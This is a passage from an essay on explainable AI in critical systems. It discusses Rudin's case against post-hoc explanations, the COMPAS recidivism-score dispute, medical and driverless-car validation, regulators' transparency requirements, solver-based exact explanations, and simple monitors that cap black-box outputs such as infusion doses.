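The first two steps apply to explanations that imitate the black box, as LIME's surrogate does. Those steps don't rule out exact statements about part of the black box's behaviour. For example, "With low utilisation, your score would have been 0.30" is true of the toy lender's black box and doesn't replace it. Exact SHAP values don't imitate the black box either, though readers can still misinterpret them.

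The last step is too strong as a general rule. Doctors rely on blood tests that are sometimes wrong, because they know roughly how often this happens and can repeat a test or order a different one. The error rate of attributions is seldom known, and in an emergency there may be no time for a second check. Rudin's conclusion is therefore most persuasive for the critical systems she had in mind.

She also objects on practical grounds that when a black box goes wrong, its developers have to troubleshoot two models, the black box and the explanation. She would rather people called the explanation a "summary of predictions", which would at least stop readers from mistaking it for the black box's reasoning.

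### The dispute over COMPAS

The COMPAS data used in several experiments described earlier come from a dispute about this kind of mistake. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, now called equivant, kept the formula secret.

The news organisation ProPublica tested whether the score was biased against black defendants. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes fitting a formula to the scores of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, using race, sex, age group, criminal record, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. With the other factors held equal, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

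This formula was an approximation of COMPAS made from outside, much like a surrogate. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argue that it doesn't show that COMPAS depends on race. The lowest scores at each age should belong to people with no earlier record. If age had a fixed weight in the score, as Northpointe's guide for practitioners stated, these lowest scores would lie on a straight line. The line was bent instead, with each extra year lowering the raw score by about 0.056 up to the age of 33, 0.032 from then until 50, and 0.021 after that. After the researchers subtracted this curve, the rest of the score did not necessarily depend on race.

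ProPublica grouped everyone aged 25 to 45 together. On the reconstructed curve, a 25-year-old scores about 0.8 higher than a 45-year-old whose other answers are the same. If the black defendants in this group were younger on average, an effect of age could have appeared in ProPublica's formula as an effect of race.

The reconstruction is also an approximation. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 22 questionnaire items about education, work and substance abuse, and they acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm their conjecture.

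Northpointe replied that its guide gave an "informal description", and that every agency using the score has full access to how it works. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) points out that the informal description is an equation, and that defendants don't have that access. In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using the score as advice, as long as their reports warn that the company keeps its weighting of the factors secret.

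The two sides disagreed about how many facts the score uses. Rudin counted more than 130, and warned that if clerks mistype 1% of the answers, over half of the questionnaires will contain an error. For 130 answers, the figure is 73%. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objects that most of the 137 questionnaire items assess a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the score for violent crime uses at most 26, which would lower the figure to 23%.

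Another of ProPublica's findings required only counting outcomes, not guessing the model's reasons. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of the black defendants had been given a medium or high score, compared with 23% of the white defendants. ProPublica's critics dispute what this means. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* concludes that ProPublica used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias, and Rudin and colleagues found that a model based on age alone would be just as "unfair" by this measure. But the comparison doesn't depend on how COMPAS uses age.

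COMPAS is a black box because its formula is secret, and publishing the formula would settle most of this argument. The case is therefore weak evidence about models that are too complex for people to understand, but it does show that intelligent people with plenty of data can draw the wrong conclusion from an approximation, and that others can't easily prove them wrong.

Rudin thinks courts don't need such a score. She describes a model with three rules that is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge can see at once what these rules leave out. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing from the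 score.

### Is thorough testing enough?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that doctors should not depend on a post-hoc explanation of a single case, because nobody can tell whether it is sound. They consider rigorous validation a better safeguard, which means testing the model on new patients, including patients from other hospitals. They see more use for explanations of how a model behaves in general.

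The philosopher Alex John London defends opaque tools on similar grounds. His examples, recounted in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, are aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium, which stabilises mood for reasons nobody can yet explain. London also warns that choosing a less accurate model because it is readable can lead to deaths. If a black box missed 5% of cancers and a readable model missed 7%, the readable model would miss 200 more cases among 10,000 patients with cancer.

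Rudin would reply that this gap often doesn't exist, and she says she has yet to find a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box. The two positions conflict only where the gap is real, so developers have to measure it before choosing between them.

It is less clear whether drugs are a good comparison. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers and found no consensus. Some papers object that a drug's measured effect usually carries over to new patients, while a model's accuracy can drop sharply at another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but when a hospital in Thailand used it, poor lighting made many of the images unusable.

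Blackman and Veerapen answer that doctors can anticipate such failures if they know how the developers built and tested the model, and that a sensible-looking explanation doesn't guarantee that the model will work elsewhere. This seems right, because a heatmap would not have improved the lighting, while a trial in that hospital would have revealed the problem.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should have both explanations and clinical trials. Trials are slow and expensive, so they suggest using explanations to discard clinically implausible models before a trial begins. They also think explanations of single cases work better for health records than for images. A clinician can judge whether it makes sense for a model to rely on a patient's glucose level, but a highlighted patch of an image may not show which feature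 in it the model used.

Screening models by plausibility is risky, though. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) simulated 20,000 hospital patients. They decided in advance what caused kidney disease, trained a model to predict it, and used TreeSHAP to explain the model. The model predicted well, but SHAP ranked insulin prescriptions as the most important feature. Insulin had no effect on the disease in the simulation. Diabetes caused both the prescriptions and the disease, and the model had no record of diabetes. The model also predicted lower risks for older patients, although age raised the risk in the simulated population as a whole. The pattern was reversed among hospital patients because older people had many other reasons to be in hospital.

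SHAP described the model correctly in both respects. A doctor could still have rejected a good model because its explanations contradicted medical knowledge, or acted on those explanations and stopped a patient's insulin. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* cites such mistaken rejections as a reason to base trust on validation and on studies of how the model affects care. Carriero and colleagues add that readable models have the same problem, since a rule learned from these patients would contain the same reversed pattern.

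Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, complain that critics reject explanations for failing to solve every problem. They cite an experiment in which heatmaps made radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate, though other trials with clinicians have been less encouraging. They recommend that doctors also be told about the model's reliability, training data and known weaknesses when they are given an explanation. Even on this view, an attribution is one piece of evidence for a doctor to weigh, and does not establish that a particular output is right.

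### Driverless cars and the limits of testing

Driverless cars are a good test of whether measured performance is enough. Passengers aren't told which inputs made the car brake, and people judge the cars largely on how often they crash. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published comparisons in which its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That safety record is a better reason to ride in one than any explanation of how it steers.

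Showing that a self-driving car is safe from its driving record takes a lot of driving. If fatal accidents happen at a rate of r per mile, the probability of having none in n miles is about e^(−rn), so a company needs about 3/r miles without a death to be 95% confident that the true rate is below r. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, close to that of US drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that this would take 275 million miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them builds up sooner. A major software update weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

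Few critical systems are used that much before people have to decide whether to trust them. For large airliners, the usual target is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same formula, showing that an airliner meets this target through testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. Aviation authorities therefore have to examine how a system was designed and built as well as how it has performed.

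Crash rates also don't show a company what to fix. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, which made the car pull over. The company needed this explanation of a single case to prevent a repeat. It came from the car's records of its software's output at each moment, which are much better evidence than an approximation computed afterwards.

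### What regulators ask for

In November 2025, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), they prepare for AI that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would classify systems by how much authority they have and set the assurance it requires according to their effect on safety. Explainability is one element, along with technical robustness, human oversight and risk reduction. A second proposal is meant to link the specifications to existing aviation rules.

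EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning separates explanations that help developers and accident investigators from those that pilots or controllers need while they work. An attribution could contribute to the first kind, for example by suggesting that a runway detector responds to the runway and not to the grass beside it, but it would not show that the detector works reliably. For that, EASA looks to "learning assurance", which covers data quality, the training process, and tests of how the model performs on new and disturbed inputs. The paper accepts that developers may not be able to open the black box far enough, and then requires them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways, such as monitoring the system in operation.

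In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether doctors can understand the basis for its recommendations. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals if it meets several conditions. One is that the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for the exemption.

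The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this condition in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. The 2022 version recommended a plain-language description of the algorithm's logic, the data behind it, the results of clinical validation, and relevant facts about the patient, including any missing data. A SHAP chart could supply only a small part of this, which is not enough to get the exemption. It shows which inputs moved the score, but not whether the recommendation has a sound medical basis. A company whose black box fails the condition may still be able to sell it as a regulated device, sometimes without attributions, if it has adequate evidence that the device is safe and effective.

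In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts jointly published non-binding transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. The principles recommend telling users about a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. An attribution could help communicate the logic, but "when available" also allows for devices whose logic nobody can describe. Padmanabhan and colleagues also mention a draft seven-step framework from January 2025 for judging whether an AI model is credible. It applies to models that companies use to support drug applications, and the evidence it calls for depends on how much a decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be.

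In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles. Under it, manufacturers are expected to build an assurance argument, which explains why the AI parts of a vehicle are safe enough and supports each claim with evidence. An attribution could support a narrow claim, such as that a pedestrian detector responds to people's outlines rather than the pavement they usually stand on. But to show that the detector rarely misses a pedestrian, the manufacturer needs test results from many roads and many kinds of weather.

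### Exact answers for the uncovered cases

Developers of a critical system can avoid approximate explanations by using an interpretable model for every case. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, which would at least force them to try such models. The developer of a hybrid could also try one on the cases that the hybrid's interpretable part does not cover. In some of the experiments described earlier, these cases were so few that the black box hardly mattered.

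Leonelli objects that Rudin's choice no longer exists in many fields, because nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. He proposes having the language model extract facts from a text and pass them to a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities that experts write in advance and anyone can inspect. The network would do the reasoning. If a person applied for a benefit, for instance, the network would always consider their employment, income, residency and contributions. However, Leonelli describes the translation from text to network as unsolved, and if the language model misread someone's income, the network would reason from a false fact.

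Developers who keep the black box may still be able to get exact explanations from it. They translate the model into logical conditions and use a solver, a program that either finds an input meeting a set of conditions or proves that there is none. For the refused toy applicant, the procedure would be:

1. Start with all three facts: a missed payment, high utilisation and a short history.
2. Drop the short history, and ask the solver for an applicant with the other two facts whom the lender approves. There is none, so the short history can go.
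3. Drop high utilisation as well. The solver finds someone with a missed payment and low utilisation, who scores 0.30 and gets the loan, so high utilisation has to stay.
4. Put it back and drop the missed payment. The solver finds someone with a score of 0.20 who gets the loan, so the missed payment has to stay too.

The result, "a missed payment and high utilisation", is a sufficient explanation. Unlike an anchor, it has no exceptions, so it is as exact as one of the hybrid's own rules, and the lender could consider adding it to those rules.

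*No silver bullet* argues that even interpretable models need explanations. Suppose the toy lender used a decision tree that checked credit history first, then applied the same tests for payments and utilisation on both branches. This applicant's path through the tree would include the short credit history even though it made no difference to the decision, and the procedure above would remove it.

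The procedure needs only one question per feature, but the time to answer each question can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Neural networks tend to be much harder for solvers than collections of trees. An explanation may also have to fix dozens of measurements at their exact values, which would make it correct but of little use to a doctor. The proof applies only to the model's behavior, so if the model has learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk, a formally verified explanation will include that mistake without identifying it as one.

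### Handing over or limiting the output

A system can also give no answer when no rule applies, and pass the case to a person. Nobody then has to trust an approximate explanation, because there is no black-box output to explain. If the rules cover 70% of cases, people would have to decide 30,000 of every 100,000, which would take 5,000 hours at ten minutes each. That may be practical for parole hearings, but a pilot may have only seconds to take over, and could be worse at the task from lack of practice.

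People are also hard to interpret. Rudin and colleagues warn that judges who decide without data can be more biased and less consistent than a risk score. Handing a case to a person therefore helps only if that person has enough time and relevant information, and it makes sense to check their decisions the same way as the model's.

When a person can't take over in time, a simple monitor can limit what the black box does. Suppose a black box recommends doses for an infusion pump. The monitor calculates the highest safe dose from the patient's weight and the amount already given, and blocks anything above it. Engineers can read and test the whole monitor, even though they can't read the black box. If the black box recommends a dangerous overdose once in 10,000 doses, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of these, a dangerous overdose reaches a patient about once in 10 million doses.

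That calculation assumes that the two fail independently. If someone enters the patient's weight wrongly and both use it, they will fail together, so the monitor should have its own source of information where possible. It also needs a safe fallback. Stopping a painkiller for a minute is usually harmless, but stopping a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure may not be.

A monitor only works if a simple test can detect a dangerous output. A maximum dose or a minimum distance between two aircraft is easy to check, but no such limit separates right from wrong cancer diagnoses, or right from wrong predictions that a prisoner will reoffend.
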